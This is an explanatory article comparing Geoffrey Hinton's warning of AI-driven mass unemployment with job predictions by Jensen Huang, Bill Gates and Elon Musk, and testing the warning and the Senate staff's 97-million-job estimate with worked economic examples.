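# Hinton's warning of mass AI unemployment compared with the job predictions of Huang, Gates and Musk

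## Where the four predictions come from

On 16 August 2026 the American business magazine Fortune published a comparison of four predictions about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect paid work. *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2026) gives three of them in its opening paragraph. Jensen Huang expects AI to transform every job and probably bring a four-day working week. Bill Gates thinks the world may soon not need people "for most things". Elon Musk believes that in "less than 20 years" most people will not have to work at all. Fore compared these with Geoffrey Hinton's warning of "massive unemployment caused by AI", and wrote that Hinton considers the other three predictions likely.

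Hinton is a British computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI systems. He left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's risks. Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of the chips that AI companies use. Gates co-founded Microsoft and now works mainly in philanthropy. Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and his companies also develop AI and humanoid robots. He and Huang both sell the technology whose effects they are predicting.

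### One article, two versions

The August article contains little new reporting. A note at its foot dates the original to 4 December 2025, and *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2025) has the same structure, three predictions and quotations from Hinton. Most of the changes update references to time. Hinton's "recent discussion" with Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, became a "November 2025 discussion". Remarks that Hinton had "recently" made to Fortune became remarks made "previously", and the date of his Nobel Prize changed from "last year" to 2024. Fore also added the year to the date of a report by Sanders, and the month and year to an estimate of OpenAI's finances by the bank HSBC. In the headline, "Bill Gates and Elon Musk" became "billionaires like Elon Musk".

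Other parts stayed the same and became outdated. The August version has no employment figures from 2026 and no new interview with Hinton. It repeats word for word from December a forecast by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that unemployment among recent graduates could reach 25% "in the next two to three years". A reader in August would therefore count from the wrong year. Gates's prediction of what would happen "soon" was eighteen months old by then.

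Both versions also cut the same words from a quotation. Hinton asked where the technology companies would get the roughly trillion dollars they are investing, and answered that a main source would be selling AI that does workers' jobs more cheaply. The student newspaper The Hoya quotes him as first acknowledging that "you can get subscription fees", which Fore replaces with an ellipsis. The omission does not reverse the meaning, but it makes the companies seem slightly more dependent on replacing workers than Hinton suggested.

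It is not unusual for the magazine to reissue a story this way. Another Hinton story, first published on 15 August 2025, has a similar note (Fortune, 2025). A careful reader can work out from the August text when Hinton spoke, but later coverage left out the date.

On 17 August the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan published a summary under a headline that translates as "'Godfather of AI' warns: mass unemployment is coming". Al Bayan's *«عراب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يحذر* (2026) described the warnings as "new" but gave no date for them. It said Hinton called mass unemployment inevitable, whereas Fore quotes him as saying only that it seems "very likely to a large number of people". It also reported reactions from The Guardian, The Washington Post and Nikkei Asia, without naming an article or author for any of them.

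On the same day, International Business Times UK published *'Godfather of AI' Warns Tech Firms Are Selling AI* (2026), which reported the warning in the present tense and, in its summary, placed the risk of mass unemployment "in the coming decade". Hinton had not given that timeframe. According to Fore, he told Sanders that "10 years out, we have no idea what's going to happen". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, announced that Hinton would join Sanders again for a bipartisan hearing, but it was set for September 2026, after the article had already circulated.

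### When and where each of them spoke

The remarks span about ten months of 2025. Musk has two entries in the table because he made the prediction twice within a couple of weeks.

| Speaker | Date | Occasion | Key phrase or claim | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Gates | 4 February 2025 | *The Tonight Show*, American television | People not needed "for most things" | About ten years |
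| Jensen Huang | 28 August 2025 | Interview on Fox Business | Every job changes; a four-day week is likely | None in Fortune's account |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 18 November 2025 | Conversation with Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University, Washington | "massive unemployment caused by AI" | None; he calls the view ten years ahead fog |
| Elon Musk | 19 November 2025 | US-Saudi Investment Forum, Washington | Work will be optional | 10 to 20 years |
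| Elon Musk | Late November 2025 | Podcast of the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath | Most people will not have to work | "less than 20 years" |

The Hinton event was on Tuesday, November 18th, the date that both a Georgetown University page and the student press give. *AI*, the recap by the event's host, the Georgetown Institute of Politics and Public Service, gives the date as "Tuesday, November 19th", but the 19th was a Wednesday.

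Sanders brought these predictions together before Fortune did, within about a week of the Georgetown event. In a message to Vermonters, *The extraordinary opportunities and dangers that AI and robotics pose*, he quoted Musk, Gates and Hinton one after another and asked what would become of tens of millions of workers if the three were "even half right". Musk had made the remark quoted there, that "probably none of us will have a job", at a technology conference in Paris in May 2024. In an opinion piece for The Guardian, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders again cited Musk and Gates, this time with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

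Sanders cited the forecasts as evidence of a single danger, so it hardly mattered whether they agreed in detail. Their agreement matters more in Fortune's version, which adds Huang's prediction and the claim that Hinton thinks all of them likely. Huang's prediction is the mildest and the hardest to read as a warning.

### Did Hinton say that the billionaires are right?

Both headlines credit Hinton with the view that Musk is right about the future of work. The article supports this only with a paraphrase, that the predictions are "not just plausible, they're likely", and the quotation about massive unemployment. That quotation is not about a four-day week or whether anyone will need to earn a living in twenty years, so a person could accept all of it and still think Huang and Musk are both wrong.

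The host institute has posted a recording of the evening, and several outlets reported or transcribed parts of the conversation. The nearest thing to an endorsement from Hinton is in a Business Insider report excerpted by the aggregator Briefly. According to Briefly's *The godfather of AI doesn't think CEOs have thought about one big*, Sanders asked Hinton about Gates's prediction that humans will not be needed for most things and Amodei's prediction about entry-level jobs. Hinton replied that these "are probably right". The December headline therefore has some basis for including Gates, though Hinton was agreeing to a one-line summary that left out the kinds of work Gates expects people to keep for themselves.

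The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025) and the Georgetown Institute of Politics and Public Service both report that Sanders brought up Musk as an investor. In the Voice's account, Sanders said that Musk and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, do not lie awake worrying about working people. *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment* (Combs, 2025), in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, reports that Sanders asked Hinton whether Musk, Bezos and two other technology billionaires were concerned about massive unemployment. "They should be but I don't think they are," Hinton said, adding that many of them had not thought through the social disruption it would cause. Hinton was criticizing how such people think about the future of work, so his remarks are an odd basis for a headline saying that they are right about it.

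Huang's name does not come up in any of these accounts of the conversation.

The order of events is another difficulty. Musk spoke at the investment forum the day after Georgetown, and on Kamath's podcast later still, so Hinton cannot have been judging the "less than 20 years" that Fore sets beside his warning. He may well have known the general idea, since Musk had been voicing it since at least 2024. But he was also reluctant that evening to look so far ahead. *Can AI and Society As We Know It Coexist?* (2025), a post on the conservative American blog Hot Air that transcribes long passages of the conversation, quotes him comparing prediction to driving fast down a freeway "while looking through the rear view mirror". He said that ten or fifteen years earlier, researchers like himself would have said today's chatbots were 30 to 50 years away. His "probably right" on Gates, whose forecast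 covers a decade, is already hard to reconcile with that caution, and agreement with a forecast reaching twice as far would be harder to reconcile.

These accounts suggest that Hinton broadly agreed with Gates and with Amodei, whom neither headline mentions. None of them quotes him endorsing Musk's prediction or Huang's, although he could have done so in a part of the recording they leave out. The August revision made the headline less accurate because it removed Gates, whose prediction Hinton accepted, and kept Musk. Other outlets have repeated the claim in firmer terms. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Says Future Jobs Won’t Come Close* said that Hinton had "reaffirmed" the predictions of Musk, Huang and Gates, and presented Fore's paraphrase as something Hinton "stated".

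### The terms, with an office of ten people

Each of the four predictions concerns a different quantity, though headlines treat "jobs", "work" and "unemployment" as the same subject. An invented office of ten people who process insurance claims can illustrate the differences. Each person works five eight-hour days a week, so together they work 400 hours and close 800 claims a week.

A task is one activity within a job, such as reading a claim form or telephoning a claimant. A job is one person's paid position, made up of many tasks. The office has ten jobs, and for simplicity each consists of the same ten tasks. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If AI can help with six of the ten tasks, each job has an exposure of 60%. No one can tell from that figure whether the job will be cut. The clerk may be dismissed, handle the same claims faster, or spend the hours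 saved on claimants with complicated cases.

Productivity is output per hour worked. The office starts at 800 ÷ 400 = 2 claims an hour. Suppose that AI raises this to 2.5, a gain of 25%. The usual 800 claims now take 800 ÷ 2.5 = 320 hours, and the manager has several ways of using the difference:

- Keep all ten people on 32 hours each, a four-day week (10 × 32 = 320).
- Keep eight people on 40 hours and dismiss two (8 × 40 = 320).
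- Keep all ten on 40 hours and close 1,000 claims, provided that customers bring in another 200.

Productivity is 2.5 claims an hour in every case, so Huang's shorter week and Hinton's unemployment can start from the same technical improvement. The outcome depends on how much more work there is to do and who benefits from the hours saved. Ma (2025) quotes Hinton in Fortune on 1 November as saying that higher productivity in many industries "should be good" and that the problem lies in "how we organize society".

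If the manager now dismisses two people, the office has displaced two workers, because displacement is the loss of a particular job to automation, whether or not the worker finds another. Suppose the office also creates a post for someone to check the AI system's decisions and gives it to one of the two. Displacement is still two, but net job loss, which is jobs lost minus jobs created over the same period, is one. Hinton's warning depends on the net figure, since Fore reports that he accepts that AI will create jobs but expects far fewer than it eliminates. An estimate of displacement alone, however large, cannot confirm or refute him because it leaves out the new jobs.

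The official statistics count people. To illustrate them, we can treat the ten people as a country's entire adult population. Nine now have jobs and the tenth is looking for one. The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job, here 1 in 10, or 10%. The participation rate is the share of adults who are working or looking for work, here all ten, or 100%.

If the tenth person becomes discouraged and stops looking, the unemployment rate drops to zero (0 of 9) even though nobody has found a job. The rate excludes people who have given up, so the change shows up only in the participation rate, which falls to 90%. Someone who checks Hinton's warning against the unemployment rate alone could therefore miss some of the people he is worried about.

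Musk's prediction is even harder to detect in these numbers. He predicts that work will become optional because people will be able to live well without earning. Suppose nine of the ten people stay home on those terms and one keeps processing claims because she likes it. Unemployment is then zero and participation is 10%. Both rates would be the same if the nine had lost their jobs, had no income and had stopped looking for work. A statistician would have to look at what the nine live on to tell the two cases apart.

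## Hinton's argument for mass unemployment

Hinton did not lay out his case at Georgetown as a formal argument. He was answering Sanders's questions on 18 November 2025, and the steps came up at different points in the evening. The published accounts of the conversation contain four premises:

1. AI will match or exceed people at most work.
2. Workers who lose their jobs will have no others to go to, because AI will be able to do those as well.
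3. The companies investing about a trillion dollars in chips and data centers expect to earn it back by selling cheaper replacements for workers.
4. AI will create some jobs, but far fewer than it eliminates.

Hinton supported the claim about AI's abilities by appealing to expert opinion. In the passages that Hot Air transcribes, he told Sanders that nearly all the experts who understand how AI works believe it will become smarter than people. He was talking about whether AI might take control from humans, but the argument about jobs needs the same assumption. *What I Learned From Bernie Sanders and Geoffrey Hinton's Conversation on AI*, a student's account (Higgins, 2025), quotes Hinton as saying that if AI gets as smart as people or smarter, "any job they might do ..."

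That sentence is conditional and concerns a technology that does not yet exist. Hinton's main example was call center workers, whom he described, according to the Georgetown Institute of Politics and Public Service, as cheap, poorly trained labor that cheaper and more capable AI is already replacing. His warning combines a long-term claim about machines that can do any job with a short-term claim about routine office work. Economists who disagree with him often address only the second.

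### What AI can do as of December 2026

The strongest AI models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which The New York Times called a key tenet of computer science. The hypothesis is a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. In November, mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in their field, with the help of AI.

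On CNN on 28 December 2025, Hinton predicted that in 2026 AI would become able to replace "many, many jobs". Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*, also reports his reasoning that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, so in a few years it will handle software work that now takes a month. A month has about 20 working days, so going from day-long to month-long tasks takes a little over four doublings (2^4.3 ≈ 20). At Hinton's pace, that is about 30 months, which would be the middle of 2029.

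The pace could also change. Hinton said in the same interview that AI had "progressed even faster than I thought". If the doubling time were three and a half months instead of Hinton's seven, AI would be able to do month-long tasks in early 2028.

But AI has improved fastest on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs or a proof that holds. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. Most jobs include both kinds of task. A supervisor can check whether a claims clerk followed the written rules, but the clerk also has to judge whether a claimant is lying and when to make an exception to a rule.

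Reliability is another obstacle to replacing a whole worker, because small error rates compound over long jobs. If a case has twenty steps and each independently succeeds 98% of the time, the whole case comes out right only about two-thirds of the time (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). An employer would still want someone to catch the errors.

All of this is desk work. A model that can prove theorems would need a robot body to change a dressing or rewire a house.

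Hinton's first premise is therefore already true of many tasks but not yet of most jobs. *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published in Chicago Booth Review in November 2026, similarly says that AI may take over many tasks within jobs, but perhaps not the jobs themselves. Informed people disagree by a decade about when that will change. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in November 2026 that AI will probably match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

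### Will displaced workers have other jobs to go to?

Economists' standard objection to warnings like Hinton's is that they rest on the lump-of-labor fallacy, the assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that any work a machine takes over leaves less for people. The name dates from the 1890s, when the British economist David Schloss applied it to workers who thought that working harder would use up their colleagues' share.

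The insurance office with ten clerks shows why the assumption is wrong. Suppose AI lets eight clerks handle all the claims and the manager dismisses two. Each claim now costs less to process. The insurer either lowers its premiums, which leaves customers with more money for restaurant meals or house repairs, or keeps the difference as profit, which its owners spend or invest. Either way, the businesses that receive the money need staff. The two clerks may have a hard year, and their next jobs may pay less, but the total number of jobs need not fall. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900 and fewer than 2% are today, and the workers who left farming did not stay unemployed.

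According to the host institute's recap, Hinton said that workers displaced by earlier technologies usually found other employment. But he argues, in remarks quoted by Combs, that AI is "very different" because the workers it displaces "won't have other jobs to go to" once it is as smart as people. Farm workers could move to factories and offices because a tractor cannot assemble a radio or answer a letter. If a machine could learn any new job as quickly as the displaced worker, and do it more cheaply, employers would buy more machines to meet the extra demand for meals and repairs.

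This reply does not commit the fallacy, because Hinton can accept that the amount of work will grow without limit and still doubt that people will do it. Economists have other answers. The main one is comparative advantage, the principle that people can find paid work even when machines are better at everything, as long as there are not enough machines to do it all. But the usual appeal to past automation in farming and factories does not answer Hinton, because no earlier machine could do nearly everything a person can.

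His reply holds only if AI becomes as capable as people at every kind of work. Until then, displaced workers can move to work that AI still does badly, as workers did in the past.

Hinton himself has applied the economists' reasoning to health care. In June 2025, on the YouTube series *The Diary of a CEO*, he said that if doctors became five times as efficient, everyone could have five times as much health care for the same price. Ma (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*, quotes his reason: "There's almost no limit to how much health care people can absorb". The same arithmetic applies to any occupation. The number of workers needed is the amount of work demanded divided by the output of each worker, so if both increase fivefold, employment stays the same.

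For most other work, Hinton seems to assume that demand will not keep up. On CNN he said that software projects would need "very few people". If AI made each engineer ten times as productive, and customers wanted four times as much software because it was much cheaper, employment would fall to 40% of its former level (4 ÷ 10). If customers wanted ten times as much, employment would not change. Hinton's conclusion depends on how much demand for software grows, but he did not say how much growth he expects.

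The health care exception is also hard to reconcile with what Hinton said at Georgetown. If AI could do any job, it could supply the additional health care without doctors. The exception makes sense only while AI can help doctors but not replace them, and during that period other workers may be safe for the same reason.

### The balance of new jobs and lost ones

It is difficult to tell how firmly Hinton believes that new jobs will be far fewer. His claim in the Georgetown conversation is available only in Fore's paraphrase. Less than three weeks earlier, in an interview with Bloomberg Television on 31 October 2025, he was more tentative. Earlier technologies created jobs as well as destroying them, but according to *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments* (Ma, 2025), he said only that it was not clear to him that AI would do the same.

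If AI reaches the point where it can do any job, Hinton's claim that it will eliminate more jobs than it creates needs no separate evidence, since AI could fill most of the new jobs too. Until then, the claim has to be tested against evidence, and job losses are much easier to see than job gains. Reporters can count the two clerks an insurer dismisses when it mentions AI as a reason. But if the insurer's customers spend what they save on premiums at a restaurant, and the restaurant hires a waiter, nobody records that as a job AI created. Lists of new occupations, such as checking an AI system's decisions, miss most of these indirect jobs. Hinton may turn out to be right, but neither layoff announcements nor a short list of new job titles can establish that, and total employment is a better test.

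### Earning back a trillion dollars

Hinton's argument about investment is the most concrete part of his case and the easiest to quantify. At Georgetown he said that the companies were "really betting" on AI replacing workers. He had gone further in the Bloomberg interview. When asked whether such investments could pay off without destroying jobs, he answered, "I believe that it can't."

The calculation needs some assumptions. Suppose that companies spend $1 trillion once and have to recover it in five years, roughly the useful life of the chips, with a return of 10% a year. The yearly payment is then

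1,000 × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10^−5) ≈ $264 billion.

Suppose also that 40 cents of every dollar of revenue goes on electricity, staff and other running costs. The companies then need $264 billion ÷ 0.6 = $440 billion in revenue a year. That is about 3.4% of the roughly $13 trillion that American employers pay in wages and salaries each year. For comparison, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026.

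If all of the $440 billion in revenue came from replacing American workers, the wages saved would have to exceed that revenue, because no employer would switch to AI without keeping some of the savings. The wages saved equal the revenue divided by the share of those wages that goes to the AI seller. The job figures below assume 160 million employees earning an average of about $81,000.

| | Seller keeps half of the saved wages | Seller keeps a fifth |
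|---|---|---|
| Wages replaced each year | $880 billion | $2.2 trillion |
| Share of the US wage bill | 6.8% | 17% |
| Jobs at average pay | about 11 million | about 27 million |

These are total job losses, not yearly ones, because an employer that replaces a worker with AI saves that worker's wages every year. If none of the displaced workers found another job and all of them kept looking, the unemployment rate would rise by about 6 percentage points in one case and 16 in the other. The smaller increase would be similar to that in a severe recession, and the larger would raise US unemployment to a level last reached in the 1930s.

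In this calculation, competition increases the number of jobs replaced, because AI companies that undercut one another each keep a smaller share of the savings and have to replace more workers to earn the same revenue. But the rest of the savings goes to employers and their customers, who can spend it on things that other people make, so more of the displaced workers should find new jobs.

Other assumptions would change the totals. Call center workers earn less than average, so companies would have to replace more of them to save the same amount. At $40,000 each, $880 billion is the pay of 22 million people. If half of the revenue came from abroad, the American figures would halve. The spending is also unlikely to stop at a trillion. Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon alone were expected to spend $420 billion in their next fiscal year, according to Ma's report on the Bloomberg interview.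 At that rate, if equipment lasts five years, they would have $2.1 trillion worth in service at any time, and the shares of the wage bill would rise to about 14% and 36%. However, some of that equipment is used for ordinary cloud computing, not to replace workers.

So the investment could imply job losses large enough to be called "massive", but only if nearly all of the revenue comes from replacing workers. The Hoya quotes Hinton as mentioning one alternative, subscription fees, but these would fall well short at today's prices. At $20 a month, raising $440 billion a year would require about 1.8 billion paying subscribers. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, including those who pay nothing.

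A better alternative is to charge employers for making their workers more productive. If AI raised every American employee's output by 6.8%, and employers could sell the extra output, the gain would be worth the same $880 billion to them. An AI company that charged half of that would collect its $440 billion, or $2,750 per employee a year, without anyone losing a job. In the insurance office, all ten clerks would stay and close 1,000 claims a week instead of 800.

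Hinton's "I believe that it can't" is therefore too strong. The arithmetic is the same for a company that replaces workers and one that helps them, and the difference is whether customers want more of what the workers produce. Replacement may still be easier to sell, because a manager can see the saved salary in next year's budget, while higher output brings in money only if somebody buys it.

The investment is also a poor guide to what will happen, because investors can be wrong. Fore cites a November 2025 estimate by the bank HSBC that OpenAI would not make a profit before 2030. If AI replaces fewer workers than investors hoped, the investors may lose much of their trillion dollars, and most of the workers they hoped to replace will still have their jobs.

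### Who would buy the products?

Hinton also said at Georgetown that many technology billionaires had not grasped that if their plans leave workers unpaid, "there will be nobody to buy their products".

This is wrong if taken literally. Economists since Jean-Baptiste Say in the early nineteenth century have pointed out that everything an economy produces is also somebody's income. When a company stops paying a clerk, the money goes to its owners as profit, to the AI company as revenue or to customers through lower prices. They can still spend it, though they might buy different things, such as more luxuries and fewer necessities.

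In 1936, John Maynard Keynes gave the main reason to doubt this answer. People can save part of their income, and businesses do not always invest what others save, so total spending can fall short of what the economy can produce. Rich people save a larger share of their income than clerks do. Suppose the workers in the milder case above spent 90% of the $880 billion they used to earn, and those who now receive the money spend half of it. Spending would fall from $792 billion to $440 billion, a drop of $352 billion, or about 1% of what the US produces in a year.

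A shortfall of that size would hurt, but governments have ways to fill it. Central banks can cut interest rates so that companies and households borrow and spend more, and legislatures can tax the profits and pay benefits to the unemployed. The AI companies' own spending on data centers also adds to demand while it lasts. If most people lost their wages, the gap would be far larger. Lower interest rates alone could hardly close it, so somebody would have to give people money. Hinton does not think this would be enough. In September 2025, he told the Financial Times that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, "won't deal with human dignity".

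The billionaires' self-interest is unlikely to prevent the problem either. An insurer that dismisses two clerks saves two salaries and loses at most two customers, because the clerks' lost spending is spread over thousands of other businesses. Each company gains by replacing its workers, even if all of them would be better off if none did. This supports Hinton's complaint that the people in charge have not thought it through, although doing so would not give any one of them a reason to stop.

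The point about customers is also a problem for his argument about investment. If mass unemployment ruined the market for what businesses sell, those businesses could not afford the AI, and the investors would not get their trillion dollars back. The bet on replacing workers could hardly keep paying off after such a collapse in demand unless governments gave customers money to spend.

### Driving in fog

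Hinton compared forecasting AI to driving in fog, where a driver can see clearly at 100 yards but can't see anything at 200. He told Sanders, "We can see clearly for a year or two," but said we can't see ten years ahead.

The comparison suits a technology that improves by doubling, because small disagreements about the rate of improvement lead to large differences in long-range forecasts. If one forecaster expects the length of tasks AI can do to double every seven months and another expects it to double every twelve, their predictions will differ by a factor of 1.6 after one year and about 140 after ten.

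Parts of Hinton's warning are already visible: the companies' investments, their reasons for making them, and the automation of call centers and much of programming. His claim that displaced workers will have nowhere to go depends on AI that can do any job, which is further off, by a few years or a few decades. That claim separates his warning from the long history of similar ones, but he says he cannot see that far ahead.

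Uncertainty about the future doesn't favor pessimism either, because new kinds of work are hard to foresee, as are new ways of losing it. Someone in 1900 could more easily have foreseen tractors replacing farmhands than the farmhands' great-grandchildren designing websites. Hinton told Sanders to bet that "whatever we have in 10 years, it'll be not what we expected", which would also count against mass unemployment, since many people now expect it.

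Hinton has not always followed his own caution about prediction. In the Financial Times interview, he introduced his forecast of massive unemployment with the words "What's actually going to happen", but he also said that "people who tell you what is going to happen are just being silly". He was more careful in his Georgetown remarks, saying that massive unemployment seems very likely "to a large number of people". He evidently shares that opinion, but the statement includes neither a probability nor a date.

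Hinton's warning makes most sense as a claim about risk. He defended another of his warnings this way in October 2026, after Huang said on a New York Times podcast that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. The dispute was about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. In *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), he answers that he was not predicting anything specific and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The same reasoning could justify preparing for mass unemployment, for example by strengthening unemployment insurance, even if it is unlikely. But calling mass unemployment "very likely" requires evidence about the years he says he cannot see.

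### What Hinton has said since Georgetown

Hinton's clearest statement on jobs after Georgetown came in a CNN interview in December 2025. He made a checkable forecast that AI would have the capabilities to replace many more jobs in 2026, and in programming at least, those capabilities have arrived. He did not say that employers would use them within the year, so employment figures for 2026 cannot settle whether he was right.

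By the fall of 2026, most of Hinton's reported remarks were about whether people would keep control of AI. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is closer than expected, according to Forbes Australia. He was speaking about safety, but the claim also strengthens his premise about what AI will be able to do. His quarrel with Huang also continued over safety. On 30 November, the Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald reported Hinton's view that researchers who believe AI threatens humanity would be irresponsible to keep silent.

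One report from these weeks does discuss jobs, but it is weak evidence. It is an article published on Sina Finance on 1 December, with a notice that AI generated it. Citing the technology site InfoQ, the article says Hinton believes the leaders of AI companies do not intend mass unemployment, which would be a side effect of their attempts to make enormous profits. It also says Hinton conceded that his 2016 forecast about radiologists underestimated how complex their job is.

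If the report is accurate, Hinton's tone has softened since the autumn of 2025, when he told Bloomberg that the big companies were "betting on" massive job replacement. His position has changed less, since a company can plan to sell replacements for workers without wanting millions of people to be unemployed, and he had already said at Georgetown that the billionaires had not thought through the consequences. His concession about radiologists is potentially more important. The mistake he describes is judging a whole job by the task that a machine does best, and he could be repeating it in his warning about other occupations.

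## Sanders's figure of nearly 100 million jobs

At Georgetown, Hinton did not say how many jobs he expected AI to eliminate. Six weeks earlier, Sanders had published a figure of nearly 100 million American jobs over the next decade, and his office repeated it in its announcement of the event, *Sanders and ‘Godfather of AI’ to Discuss the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

The figure comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, a report dated 6 October 2025 by the minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee. These staff work for Sanders, the committee's senior minority member. Their total before rounding was 97 million jobs, or about 57% of an American workforce of roughly 170 million.

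### How the staff reached 97 million

The staff started with O*NET, a federal database of occupations and their tasks. It lists 867 occupations, 774 of which have detailed tasks. Of the 15,638 tasks, 11,905 are core and 3,733 are supplemental, which means they matter less to the occupation.

The staff then asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from the spring of 2025, to put every task into one of four categories, according to what AI technology could do within ten years:

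- The task could not be automated.
- It could be automated with a "human-in-the-loop", meaning a person who supervises or approves the work.
- It could be partially automated.
- It could be fully automated.

The question covered automated machines as well as chatbots, so the results include truck drivers and kitchen workers. The staff combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones. They converted each score into a percentage of employees displaced, multiplied it by the number of people in that occupation in 2023, and added up the totals for all occupations.

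| Occupation | Share of jobs replaced | Jobs replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 89% | 3,310,372 |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 2,462,167 |
| Accountants and auditors | 64% | 992,214 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 47% | 1,031,940 |

The method is not precise enough to justify seven-digit figures. The staff gave no formula for turning ratings into percentages, and the results depend heavily on which formula is used. For example, an occupation might have six core tasks, each with a weight of 2, and four supplemental tasks, each with a weight of 1, for a total weight of 16. The model might rate three core tasks as fully automatable, two as partially automatable and one as not automatable, and rate all four supplemental tasks as needing a human in the loop. If partially automatable and human-in-the-loop tasks each count as half, the score is (6 + 2 + 2) ÷ 16 =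 62.5%. If only full automation counts, it is 6 ÷ 16 = 37.5%. For the roughly 1.55 million accountants, the first score would mean about 970,000 lost jobs and the second about 580,000.

The staff also did not describe checking the model's answers against the judgment of people who do the work. They cited a 2024 paper in Science by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues as a precedent for their method. That paper used both human and AI raters, but it measured exposure to AI and did not convert it into lost jobs.

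### From exposure to net job loss

GPT-4.1 rated what AI could do, but employers do not automate everything they could. They have to pay for the system, connect it to their records and persuade customers to use it. The staff acknowledged that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called their result "one potential future", in which corporations push ahead aggressively with AI.

Even if all 97 million displacements happened, the unemployment rate would depend on how many displaced workers found other jobs and how quickly. Spread evenly over a decade, the displacements would average 9.7 million a year. If each worker took six months to find another job, about 4.9 million would be unemployed at any one time, adding about 3 percentage points to the rate. If none ever found another job and all kept looking, the rate would rise by 57 points. The staff didn't estimate how many new jobs there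 would be or how long people would take to find them, so their figure is not enough to predict the unemployment rate.

Customer service representatives, Hinton's main example, illustrate how much the number of jobs exposed to AI can differ from the net number lost. The staff's figures imply that there were about 2.97 million of these workers. The assumptions below are invented except for the 83%, which is the staff's percentage, treated here as a measure of exposure.

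| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | AI could take over 83% of the working time | The work of 2.46 million people |
| Adoption | Employers automate half of that within ten years | 1.23 million |
| Checking | Correcting the AI's mistakes uses up a fifth of the time saved | 0.98 million |
| Demand | Cheaper service leads to 20% more inquiries | 0.59 million displaced |
| New jobs | Seven jobs appear elsewhere for every ten lost | 0.18 million net job loss |

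After the checking step, the work takes 67% of the original hours. With 20% more inquiries it takes 80% (0.67 × 1.2), so a fifth of the jobs disappear.

Displacement reaches the staff's figure of 2.46 million if employers automate everything they can, nobody has to check the results and demand stays flat. That figure is also the net job loss only if no new jobs appear anywhere. Even if employers automated only 80% of what AI could do, displacement would be about 1.6 million, more than half the occupation, if demand did not grow. The calculation also depends on managers being able to combine the leftover tasks of several people into one job. That is fairly easy in a call center, where everyone does similar work, and much harder in an office with a single accountant.

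### Why Goldman Sachs gets 15 million

In June 2026 the investment bank Goldman Sachs published a much lower estimate. Joseph Briggs, who leads its global economics research, said in the bank's podcast *How will AI impact the labor market* that AI would displace about 9% of American workers, or 15 million people, over ten years.

Briggs assumed that AI would raise productivity by 15% once employers had fully adopted it, then estimated job losses from the historical relationship between such gains and job losses, rather than by assessing which tasks AI could do. The Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* (2026) reports that a 1% gain in productivity from technology has tended to raise the rate of job destruction by about half a percentage point over two years. Multiplying 15 by one half gives only 7.5%, so the bank's actual ratio must be closer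 to 0.6.

Goldman's own estimate had risen since January, when Briggs and a colleague, Sarah Dong, expected AI to displace 6% to 7% of jobs (Fortune, 2026). PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* attributes the increase to a new method that tracks the flow of workers out of existing jobs. Both estimates assumed a 15% productivity gain, so the increase does not mean the bank expected more from AI.

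The staff's estimate is still more than six times as large as Goldman's, partly because the staff consider more work automatable. In January, Briggs and Dong put the automatable share at 25% of all work hours. The staff's equivalent seems to be around 57%, partly because they asked about robots and other machines. The top 20 occupations on their list account for 32 million lost jobs. About 15 million of those, as many as in Goldman's entire estimate, are in mainly physical work such as stocking shelves, cleaning, driving and caring for people at home.

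The rest of the gap comes from how each estimate gets from automatable work to displaced workers. Goldman's figures imply that about one worker loses a job for every three whose work AI could do (9 ÷ 25 = 0.36), while the staff appear to count nearly all such workers as displaced. Applying Goldman's ratio would reduce the staff's 97 million to about 35 million. This comparison is rough, since Goldman did not calculate its 9% from the 25%, but it suggests that the two steps contribute about equally to the gap.

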